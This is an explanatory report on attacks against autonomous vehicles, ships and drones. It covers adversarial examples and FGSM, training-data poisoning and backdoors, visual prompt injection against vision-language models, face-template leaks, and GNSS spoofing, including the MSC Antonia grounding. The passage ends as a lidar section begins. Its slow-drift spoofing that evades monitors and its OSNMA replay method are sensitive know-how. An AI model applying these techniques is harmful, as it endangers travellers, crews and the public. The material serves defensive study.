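# Cybersecurity threats to autonomous systems: sensor spoofing, model manipulation and leaked face data

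## How autonomous systems sense, decide and store data, and where they can be attacked

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with little or no human control. Examples include driverless taxis, survey drones, uncrewed ships, household robots, and private cars while they are steering themselves. These machines have the same security problems as any networked computer, such as weak passwords and outdated software. They can also be attacked through their physical surroundings, which is rarely true of an office computer. An attacker who changes what a sensor measures, or how a learned model interprets the measurement, can change where the machine goes without logging in to it. Many of these machines also film the streets and rooms they move through, so some attackers will want the recordings more than control of the machine.

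A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed something in or take something out. The easiest way to find those points is to follow the data through one machine, and the self-driving car is a well-documented example. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, that drones and other robots differ from cars and sometimes have simpler equipment that relies heavily on satellite navigation and motion sensors. But their data goes through the steps in much the same order.

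### One second of driving

At 40 km/h on a city street, an autonomous car travels about 11 metres per second. At that speed, a control signal must be ready in under 90 milliseconds, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), and the car travels one metre in that time. The car's computers therefore repeat the chain from sensing to steering many times per second. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a research system that repeats it 20 times per second, with perception taking about 16 of the 50 milliseconds in each cycle.

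An autonomous car begins each round of decisions by reading its sensors. Cameras capture the colour and texture it needs to recognise signs and traffic lights, but they estimate distance poorly. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a list of three-dimensional positions. Radar measures distance and relative speed and works in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) gives useful ranges of up to 100 metres for cameras and 200 for lidar and radar. The report, written for the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), was an early attempt to set out what attackers could do to the AI in a car. Two other instruments track the car's own position and movement. A satellite navigation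 (GNSS) receiver uses systems such as the American GPS to find its absolute position, and an inertial unit measures its acceleration and rotation without any outside signal.

Perception software turns the raw measurements into a list of objects. Khan and colleagues describe each object in a camera image with a box around it, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Other networks mark the lanes and the open road. Sensor fusion then combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Engineers can fuse early, by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image before any detector runs, or late, by running a separate detector for each sensor and pairing the boxes that overlap by more than a set fraction. The section on lidar covers how well fusion withstands attacks.

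Localisation estimates where the car is, often to within centimetres. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the car's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If the satellite signal drops out, the system can use the inertial unit to keep updating the estimate for a while, but the error grows.

Prediction extends the tracks of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians a few seconds into the future. Planning uses those forecasts, the car's position and the route to produce a trajectory, which control converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes a layout in which these commands travel over the Controller Area Network, the car's internal data line, to the small computers that operate the hardware. The car moves half a metre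 before the cycle repeats.

Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. If the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road, prediction assigns the pedestrian a path, planning produces a stop and control applies the brakes, all working as designed. Late output can also harm driving performance. When *Beyond Planning* cut the perception rate from 20 to 5 updates a second, with a delay of a tenth of a second, performance collapsed if the car held its last command between updates.

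Some cars now use a single neural network instead of separate stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces this shift towards networks that map sensor input directly to steering and acceleration. Tesla's driving software made the change in 2024. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a hybrid, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, alongside a slower vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained that the fast part is for emergencies, such as an object appearing from behind a parked car.

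All of these designs take in light or radio signals that an outsider can influence, so they differ less for an attacker than for an engineer. A single network, however, produces fewer intermediate results, such as a list of objects, for a checking program to compare. A vision-language model can also be attacked through text, because it processes any text in view, including text placed there by an attacker.

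### What the car keeps and sends

Autonomous systems store some of the data they process. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a cycle in which cars record driving, software picks out unusual situations, engineers retrain the model on them, and the fleet receives the new version. Recordings of a human driver correcting the system are especially useful. Dede and colleagues described the same practice in 2021, with cars reporting back mainly when the model was uncertain what to do.

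Cars upload recordings and download model updates, and each direction has its own risk. The recordings can contain homes, number plates and faces. The updates reach many cars at once, so one altered file could affect a fleet. Dede and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that uses both directions. The attacker shows passing cars a sign shaped like a stop sign but with the word "SHOP". The cars stop and report an anomaly, and an employee who sees a false alarm labels the sign as one to ignore. After the retrained model is sent to the cars, a sticker that turns the T on a real stop sign into an H could make them drive past it. Because uploads can influence the model in this way, the upload channel needs to be protected like any other input.

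### Three surfaces and three goals

The car therefore has three attack surfaces: its sensors, its models, and its data pipelines (logs, uploads, training sets, model files and databases). *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) uses a similar division into input, model and data. Attacks on sensors and models are easy to confuse because either may start with something placed in front of the car. A sensor attack makes the measurement itself false, as when a lidar's point cloud contains a wall where there is only air. In a model attack, the camera records the scene accurately, and the error occurs when the model processes the image.

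Attackers may want to cause a wrong action, a loss of service or a leak of information, which security researchers call violations of integrity, availability and confidentiality respectively. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in a systematisation of knowledge (*SoK*) on weaknesses in sensor hardware, match each violation to a type of sensor attack. Sensor spoofing violates integrity by sending a sensor a false physical signal that it accepts as real. Jamming violates availability by drowning the signal in noise so that the sensor gets no reading. Snooping violates confidentiality. For instance, an eavesdropper can infer what somebody types on a touchscreen from its electromagnetic emissions.

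### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a common vocabulary for attacks on learned models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST report AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, such as an object detector, from generative ones, such as a vision-language model. For generative systems it adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions on the model's output. The main classes of attack affect the car's processing chain as follows.

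| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong | Perception, during use |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that cost the model unusual time or energy | Perception or planning, during use |
| Data poisoning | Inserts or changes training examples | Uploads and training sets, before use |
| Model poisoning | Changes the model's parameters or code | Model files from suppliers, and updates |
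| Data privacy attacks | Infer facts about the training data from a model | The trained model, during use |
| Model extraction | Works out a model's design or parameters from its answers | The trained model, during use |
| Direct prompting | Gives a generative model hostile instructions as its user | A voice or text interface |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the model will take in | The scene before a vision-language model |

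An attacker may use data poisoning to degrade a model's performance on all inputs, change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. Visual prompt injection exploits the same flaw in road vehicles, using text or symbols in a scene to influence a vision-language model.

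Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. White-box access to a commercial car's software may be unrealistic, and Vassilev and colleagues justify studying such attacks chiefly as a test against the worst case. Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute, craft an attack on it with full knowledge, and use that attack on the real target, where it often still works. Other attacks rely only on queries to the target, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Because cars are mass-produced, an attacker can also buy one and experiment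 on it. Most of the sensor studies that Xiao and colleagues review similarly assume that the attacker has studied an identical device beforehand and never touches the victim's.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. An attacker who knows every parameter of a car's detector must still put something in front of the camera to fool it. A thief with a server password can steal data without understanding neural networks.

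Vassilev and colleagues deliberately limit their taxonomy, leaving attacks on the platforms that AI runs on to ordinary cybersecurity. The table therefore doesn't include exposed robot cameras or stolen face databases. It also omits false satellite signals, because a receiver calculates its position by geometry and has no learned model to fool. Laser attacks on lidar fit the taxonomy only partly, because the false echo is a physical trick but a learned detector usually has to accept the result. In 2021, Dede and colleagues had covered attacks on both models and platforms, in scenarios that included altered road markings, a break-in over the internet and malicious updates from a manufacturer's own servers. They wrote that the evidence at the time consisted of theory and controlled experiments.

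### Adversarial examples, on a screen and on a street

Evasion attacks produce adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a learned model gets them wrong. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, y its correct label, and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the model alone and looks for a change d to the image that makes the loss large:

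maximise L(f(x + d), y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps the change small. Under one common measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Other measures limit the total change or the number of pixels changed. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, minimises the loss for that label instead.

An attacker with white-box access can search quickly because the gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method shifts all pixels at once by ε in the direction that increases the loss, d = ε · sign(∇ₓL), and stronger methods repeat smaller steps. Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values. If the model's score were a plain weighted sum with weights of size 0.001,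 moving each value by 0.01 in the worst direction would shift the score by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5, which could easily change the decision. Real networks are not plain sums, but small changes accumulate in them in a similar way. Dede and colleagues give an example in which a model labels a photograph "school bus" with a confidence of 1.00 and, after a change that is hard to see, "guacamole" with 0.98.

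That attacker edits the file. On a street the attacker can change only the object, and the car's camera takes the picture. Small alterations of angle, lighting, blur or image size are often enough to spoil a delicate pattern. Distance alone does a great deal: a sign that fills 90 by 90 pixels at 10 metres fills 30 by 30 at 30 metres, one-ninth as many. The pattern also has to survive printing, and it must stay on the sign, since nobody can adjust the sky behind it. Researchers deal with this by building the variation into the search. In the method known as expectation over transformation, they maximise the average loss over many random changes t of viewpoint and light:

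maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x + d)), y)

The resulting patterns are usually bolder and easier for a person to notice, and their effect is harder to measure. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen effect, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a detector misreads a sign in 90 per cent of images. If a car takes 20 images a second during a two-second approach, the detector still reads the sign correctly in four of the 40 images. The success rate per image does not determine whether the car stops, because that also depends on how its software combines the readings. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the research.

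### How a machine recognises a face

Leaked face data deserves separate treatment because people cannot replace their faces. Autonomous machines collect faces mostly as a by-product. A car films pedestrians to avoid them, which doesn't require identifying them. Cameras inside the cabin monitor the driver for signs of fatigue such as blinking. Dede and colleagues trace this use to the monitoring of human drivers and expect it to continue in driverless cars for passengers' comfort. A household robot films its owners at close range and may need to tell them apart from visitors. Anyone who obtains clear footage can run face recognition on it later, whatever its original purpose.

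Face recognition starts with enrolment. The software finds the face in a photograph, straightens and crops it, and passes it through a neural network that outputs a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a face template or embedding. The system stores this template with a name or an account number. When a new picture arrives, the software computes a template from it and compares the two. Engineers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people.

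A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The system multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. In a made-up example with three-number templates, the enrolled template is (2, 1, 2) and the new picture gives (2, 2, 1). The products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each arrow has length √9 = 3, so the score is 8 / 9, or about 0.89. A stranger's picture gives (1, −2, 2), also of length 3. The products add up to 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the score is 4 / 9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts the first picture and rejects the second. A higher threshold would admit fewer strangers but turn away more rightful owners, for instance in bad light.

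One-to-one matching compares a new picture with a single template to check that a person is who they claim to be. One-to-many matching searches a whole database for the closest template, so the chance of a false match grows with the number of templates. If a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching any given template, a search through 10,000 templates has about a 9.5 per cent chance of producing at least one false match (1 − 0.99999^10,000), provided the comparisons are independent.

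Attackers can try to pass for someone else at the camera, or steal photographs or templates from the database. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. Stolen templates are a risk because they are hard to protect the way websites protect passwords. A website stores only a scrambled version of a password, which must match exactly, but two photographs of one person never give exactly the same numbers. Templates may also reveal what a person looks like, since researchers have worked on template inversion, the reconstruction of a face image from a template.

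### Where the eight cases fall

The table below assigns each of the eight cases to the surface where the decisive failure occurs, although several attacks touch more than one.

| Case | Surface | Main goal | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite positions | Sensors | Wrong action | A radio signal that reaches the receiver |
| Laser attacks on lidar | Sensors | Wrong action | A line of sight to the sensor and knowledge of how it works |
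| Altered traffic signs | Models | Wrong action | The sign or the space around it; white-box or black-box |
| Written commands to vision-language models | Models | Wrong action | A place for text in the camera's view |
| Tampered training data and model files | Data pipelines | Wrong action, often on a trigger | A way into the training data or the supply of models |
| Exposed robot and car cameras | Data pipelines | Leaked information | A network connection, an account or an insider's position |
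| Breached face databases | Data pipelines | Leaked information | Entry to the server or storage that holds the records |
| Faces rebuilt from templates | Data pipelines | Leaked information | A stolen template and some means of learning how templates relate to faces |

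## False satellite positions and the grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah. The 304-metre ship was sailing from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan. Nobody was hurt. Within days, several ship-tracking companies had blamed false satellite positions.

The MSC Antonia was a conventional ship with a crew, who could look out of the window, measure the distance to the coast by radar, or stop the ship. The case still matters for uncrewed ships and drones because they rely on the same satellite signals. A false signal affects the receiver in the same way whether a person or a computer is steering, and an uncrewed craft has only the cross-checks its builders installed.

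### The evidence from tracking data

Most of the evidence comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio beacon that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, speed and course. The International Maritime Organization requires one on every passenger ship and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. The beacon takes its position from the ship's GPS receiver, so it also broadcasts the receiver's errors, which anyone who records AIS signals can study later.

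The MSC Antonia's recorded track contains large jumps, including a position some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Captain Steve Bomgardner of the tracking company Pole Star Global examined the data and concluded that the GPS unit had accepted fake signals as genuine. The analysis firm Windward had already blamed interference. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a Royal Navy office that passes security information to merchant ships, said several vessels had reported hours of interference. Its warning covered the waters from Jeddah to Port Sudan, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea*.

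The ship's receiver was very probably computing false positions. Whether these caused the grounding is less certain, because AIS data doesn't show which instruments the officers were using or whether they had noticed the fault. A navigator would soon recognize a position 80 km inland as false, but the bridge would still lack a usable satellite fix close to shallow water. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) shows that in another part of the false track, the reported positions shifted onto a straight line with a constant bearing, which could more easily pass for a real course. The operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, and the shipping association BIMCO still writes that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing, so "probable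 cause" seems a fair description.

The cost is also a little unclear. Raymaker and colleagues say the ship was immobilised for more than five weeks, with losses in the millions of dollars. But the Lloyd's List article *MSC ship sails through Bab el Mandeb for first time* describes a satellite image from 16 June of a ship the same size at a berth in Jeddah, and tracking data shows the MSC Antonia leaving on 19 June. The ship therefore probably spent part of the five weeks in port. It later sailed for China at about 18 knots, which suggests it had no serious damage.

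### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite continuously broadcasts the time and data about its own orbit. The receiver compares the time of transmission with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get a distance. From 20,000 km overhead, a signal takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so even a tiny error in the receiver's inexpensive clock would ruin the result. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and needs at least four satellites:

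ρᵢ = ‖sᵢ − p‖ + c·b, for satellites i = 1, 2, 3, 4, …

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ is the satellite's position, p is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The receiver computes the p and b that best fit all the measurements.

An attacker who controls the signals' arrival times controls the position and time that the receiver calculates. If the attacker delays every signal by the same amount, only b changes, so the receiver gets the time wrong but not the position. Unequal delays change p, and a difference of only 100 nanoseconds on one satellite changes its measured distance by 30 metres.

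Civil satellite navigation signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and they usually carry neither encryption nor proof of origin. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) notes that they reach the ground weaker than the thermal noise, so a receiver finds them only by searching for known code patterns. A transmitter a few kilometres away can easily drown out the signals. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, built the first publicly acknowledged civilian GPS spoofer in 2008. He explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna.

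Jamming leaves the receiver without a position and does not require imitating satellite signals. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes how the navigation system can then switch to another method, such as inertial navigation. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position and appears to work normally, so a backup that starts only when the signal disappears will not start. News reports often use "jamming" for both, as Schuler's article does when describing fake signals.

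An attacker can take over a receiver abruptly or gradually. In an abrupt takeover, a strong false signal breaks the receiver's lock on the real satellites. The receiver searches again, locks onto the false signal and reports a sudden jump in position, often of many kilometres. In a gradual takeover, the false signals start in step with the real ones, so the computed position barely changes. The attacker increases the power of the false signals until the receiver follows them, then slowly shifts their timing. The attacker needs a good estimate of the target's position and motion, so this method suits an attack on one vessel better than one on a whole region. In 2017, Humphreys and Jahshan Bhatti published a demonstration of how false GPS signals can be used to take hostile control of a ship.

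A false AIS track can also come from the ship itself. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes how a 333-metre tanker, the Skipper, was affected by outside interference and then probably falsified its own position on the same July day. The interference made the reported positions of several vessels circle around an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. The Skipper's operators probably began the deliberate falsification a few hours later. A radar satellite detected no ship at the position the tanker was broadcasting. When operators falsify a ship's position, the crew know where they are, and the false data is meant to mislead distant observers such as sanctions inspectors.

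### The Georgia Tech study

Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied how common spoofing is at sea. They looked for regional spoofing, in which one source outside the ships displaces the reported positions of many vessels at once. Their main data were AIS broadcasts that the company Spire Global collected by satellite and from ground stations. The data covered more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

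They began by checking each vessel's track against a Kalman filter. The filter holds an estimate of the ship's position and velocity and repeats three steps with every new report:

1. Prediction: predicted position = last estimated position + estimated velocity × time elapsed.
2. Comparison: residual = reported position − predicted position.
3. Correction: new estimated position = predicted position + K × residual.

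K is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the filter's settings assume accurate reports and close to 0 when they assume an accurate motion model. If the filter predicts a ship will be 1.85 km further on, the ship reports 1.95 km, and K is 0.8, the residual is 100 metres and the filter moves its estimate 80 metres forward from the prediction. It also corrects its velocity estimate in proportion to the residual. The model assumes constant speed and heading between reports, which is reasonable for a heavy ship over a few minutes. The team restarted the filter when two reports were more than seven minutes apart, because predictions over long gaps are poor.

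A report counted as anomalous if it broke any of three limits:

- **Deviation:** the residual was larger than 5 km.
- **Speed:** the ship appeared to move faster than 60 knots.
- **Land:** the position was on land, outside a 1 km margin along the coast.

Raymaker and colleagues made these limits generous to avoid flagging ordinary errors, such as those caused by signals reflecting off buildings, which can shift a position by hundreds of metres. Large commercial ships usually travel at well under 30 knots, and fast patrol boats sprint at 35 to 45. UKMTO (2025) is much stricter for merchant ships above 1,000 gross tons and treats any speed over 25 knots as suspicious.

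To exclude single bad reports, the team counted an episode only when at least 70 per cent of the reports in a 30-minute window were anomalous. The episode ended after two hours without an anomaly. For each episode, they drew a line from the ship's last normal position to its next one and looked for places where the lines of different vessels crossed. They treated a group of at least five crossings, each within 50 km of others, as a possible hotspot. The 50 km radius is about as far as a signal from a ground transmitter can travel before the curve of the Earth blocks it. The team excluded anomalies that matched no other vessel's as probable equipment faults or deliberate falsification.

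The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, totalling more than 31,000 hours. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. Just over half the vessels had only one episode, while 8 per cent had twenty or more. The episodes formed 31 persistent hotspots, and the team judged that at least 22 show strong evidence of spoofing. Thirteen of these match outside reports of interference, in places such as the Black Sea, the Gaza coast and the waters off China. The other nine have a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation.

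The false tracks were mostly straight lines in 14 hotspots and mostly circles in 11. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to be at the same airport in Jordan, probably because air defences were trying to mislead drones and the ships were in range. Perfect circles and airport positions don't match how ships move. In a typical hotspot, the affected ships flew the flags of 30 states, and an equipment fault wouldn't affect ships from so many countries in the same way at the same time.

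The Red Sea result connects the study to the MSC Antonia. On 21 January 2025, more than three months before the grounding, a bulk carrier called the Charmous appeared to leave its real position and follow a straight line north-east from Port Sudan. At least 11 other vessels nearby showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The false tracks ran along the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's to five decimal places, or about a metre. Raymaker and colleagues take this as a sign that the same source was still operating or had resumed. Such a close match is hard to explain by chance and strengthens the case that an outside transmitter produced the MSC Antonia's false track, but it doesn't show what happened on the bridge.

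Some of the other results are less certain. On 31 December 2024, the reported positions of nearly 200 vessels in the Gulf of Mexico jumped at the same time, along north–south and east–west lines. The team found the same pattern in public data from the US agency NOAA, so it was not a fault in the commercial feed, but no public report explains the event. Its size is also very uncertain, because the number of ships affected ranges from 13 under the strict rule for episodes to 1,196 if every anomalous report counts.

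Nobody has a list of confirmed spoofing events at sea to check the results against, so the researchers cannot measure how often their method raises a false alarm or misses an attack. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, named this as a main concern. The researchers offer indirect checks instead. At each of 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method flagged less than 1 per cent of vessels. Changing the deviation limit to anything from 2 to 10 km left all 31 hotspots in place, but requiring 90 per cent of reports to be anomalous, instead of 70, cut them to 17. Raymaker and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because the method ignores small displacements, short episodes and attacks on single ships. Missing those attacks does make the figures too low, but any undetected false alarms would make them too high. AIS data also contains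 no record of the spoofing signal itself, so the researchers cannot use it to locate a transmitter or identify who ran it.

### A jump and a drift

To see what this kind of monitoring catches, suppose an attacker adds a false movement in a ship's direction of travel. At 20 knots, the ship covers about 1.85 km in three minutes, the longest normal interval between AIS reports.

| False movement | Added distance per report | Apparent speed | Result |
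|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of 40 km | 40 km | Over 400 knots | Breaks both the 5 km and the 60-knot limit |
| Drift of 20 metres per second | 3.6 km | 59 knots | Passes |
| Drift of 1 metre per second | 180 metres | 22 knots | Passes |

The monitor flags the jump at once but misses the slow drift. The drift's first report has a residual of 180 metres, which is too small to flag, and later residuals are even smaller. They shrink because the filter starts each prediction from its latest estimate, which already includes the false movement, and gradually absorbs the extra metre per second into its estimate of the ship's speed. Meanwhile, the real error grows to 3.6 km after an hour and 86 km after a day. UKMTO's 25-knot rule would catch the faster drift but not the slower one.

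The study was designed to find abrupt spoofing across a region, so missing a slow drift isn't a flaw in it. But an attacker trying to steer one ship onto a reef would choose the slow drift, and the study's figures don't measure how often that happens. The section on combining defences covers tests that add up small residuals over time.

### Long Beach and the Strait of Hormuz

Late in the evening of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach in California reported GPS outages. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes position jumps in the AIS records. One container ship briefly appeared to exceed 100 knots, and a tanker to exceed 30. Another vessel's AIS stopped transmitting for nearly an hour. The most likely source was a scheduled GPS test at the Point Mugu Sea Range, so the interference was probably accidental.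 All the ships reached port safely. The container ship's speed would have broken the Georgia Tech limit, but the largest jumps lasted only a few minutes, too short to fill 70 per cent of a half-hour window. The Georgia Tech method would therefore probably have missed this event, which disrupted navigation across more than 100 miles.

A month later, war between Iran and the United States and Israel brought interference on a much larger scale. In the first week, jamming affected about 1,000 ships at times in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (Couronne and Malsang, 2026). Spoofing made supertankers appear to circle over dry land. Humphreys told Scientific American that he was "quite certain" Iran was responsible, and suspected that the circles were the default setting of cheap spoofing devices.

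An experienced crew recognises such a track as false and can navigate by radar and sight. Humphreys regards the other ships as the greater danger, because every AIS beacon in the area broadcasts a false position. The electronic chart therefore shows hundreds of ships in the wrong places, and large tankers need kilometres to stop or turn. An uncrewed vessel that relied on AIS to avoid collisions would have the same problem even if its own GPS receiver were perfect.

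Traffic through the strait collapsed and stayed low. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) counted 39 full transits in the week to 7 August, about 4 per cent of the pre-war average. Spoofing alone does not explain the fall, because ships also faced drone attacks and the threat of mines. The count comes from AIS, so it may omit ships that showed false positions or were not transmitting. In November, Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reported that interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

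Raymaker and colleagues found persistent anomalies in their Hormuz hotspot more than a year before the war, and they argue that monitoring could give early warning. Monitoring could certainly show captains which waters have unreliable GPS. But one case is weak evidence that it could predict a conflict, because most of their hotspots were in regions that were already tense, and few of those regions have since seen a new war.

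### Drones and aircraft

In the best-known case of drone spoofing, which is also one of the least certain, Iran reportedly used false signals in 2011 to land a US drone on its territory. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* repeats the story but cites only a web list of spoofing events for it. Experiments provide firmer evidence. Andrew Kerns, Humphreys and two colleagues studied how to capture and control an unmanned aircraft by GPS spoofing, and later researchers have tested takeover attacks on drones and attacks on satellite positioning in self-driving cars.

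Drones in a group can also check for spoofing by comparing their positions with each other. If spoofing moves only one drone, its distance from the others changes. An attacker can avoid this by shifting every drone by the same amount, which keeps the formation intact while the whole group flies to the wrong place. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) tries to detect such attacks by using the fact that a nearby transmitter is at a noticeably different distance and direction from each drone, whereas a satellite 20,000 km away is in almost the same direction from all of them.

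Spoofing and jamming incidents in civil aviation rose by about 500 per cent between January and August 2024, according to the Cobb County Courier's *From Hormuz to the cockpit*. Pilots, like ships' officers, can fall back on other instruments, but a small drone may have only an inertial unit and a camera.

### Signed navigation messages

The European satellite system Galileo now signs its data through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), so that a receiver can check where the data came from. Galileo sends each navigation message with a short code computed from a secret key, and publishes the key a little later. The receiver then recomputes the code and compares it with the one it received. A forger who waits for the key is too late, because Galileo has moved on to the next one. The receiver therefore needs its own roughly correct clock to reject messages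 that arrive after their key has become public.

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025 and is free to use. Many existing Galileo receivers need only new software to use it, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). In outdoor trials at the annual Jammertest in Norway, receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine messages from altered ones. Since December 2025, new trucks and buses in the EU have had to have OSNMA in their tachographs, the devices that record driving hours. Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). But adoption at sea will be slow. Humphreys estimates that ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date, and some use only GPS on a single frequency, so they cannot read a Galileo signature.

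The signature also covers only the content of the message, while the position depends on when the signal arrives. An attacker can pick up a genuine signed signal and rebroadcast it with a delay. Every signature is still valid, but a delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the distance the receiver calculates. The clock check limits how old the signal can be, but *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) shows how to weaken it. The attack shifts the receiver's clock to match an earlier recording, so the attacker doesn't need to relay signals live. Galileo plans to add a service that authenticates the ranging signal itself and to sign GPS navigation data, but neither will stop jamming.

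### Direction, motion and other radio signals

A receiver can also check where signals come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. If a drone tilts its antenna, signals from satellites on one side should get stronger and those from the other side weaker, while signals from a single spoofer will rise and fall together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) tested a method based on this and got promising results, but only with a stationary antenna in a few fixed orientations. The method should work better on a small drone, which tilts constantly, than on a large aircraft, which might need two antennas. An attacker with several transmitters in different places could make the false signals behave more like real ones, and researchers demonstrated an attack with distributed antennas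 in 2025.

Radio signals cannot alter an inertial unit, so its measurements can be used to check the satellite position. A 40 km jump without matching acceleration is plainly false. Slow drifts are harder to detect because inertial errors also accumulate. A constant accelerometer error of a produces a position error of ½at² after time t. An error of 0.005 m/s², plausible for a cheap unit, produces 900 metres of position error after ten minutes. A false drift of 1 metre per second adds only 600 metres in that time, so it can go unnoticed. Many systems also use the satellite position to correct the inertial unit, so a slow attack can corrupt the measurements needed to detect it. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites a slow spoofing method that other researchers designed to evade this kind of check.

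Other radio signals can provide a position independent of GPS. Zak Kassas, an electrical engineer at the Ohio State University, uses signals from mobile phone towers, Starlink satellites and weather satellites. Scientific American reports that his laboratory used only phone towers to guide a ground vehicle for nearly five kilometres in the Mojave Desert during deliberate GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of metres. These signals are stronger than GPS and spread over many frequencies, so an attacker has more to imitate. But phone towers are of little use in the open ocean, and a ship's crew may hesitate to rely on equipment that their insurer hasn't approved, since the insurer could refuse to pay after a collision.

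Eleven days after the MSC Antonia ran aground, the EU's naval mission in the Red Sea, EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), advised ships between Port Sudan and Jeddah to consider traditional, non-electronic methods of finding their position. A crew can do this by taking bearings on landmarks and comparing them with a chart. An uncrewed vessel would need cameras or radar, and software that can recognise the coast from their images.

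## Laser attacks that add or remove obstacles in lidar

A lidar, like a satellite receiver, works out distances from the travel time of a signal, but it sends the signal itself. It calculates the range r from the round-trip time t of each infrared pulse:

r = ct/2

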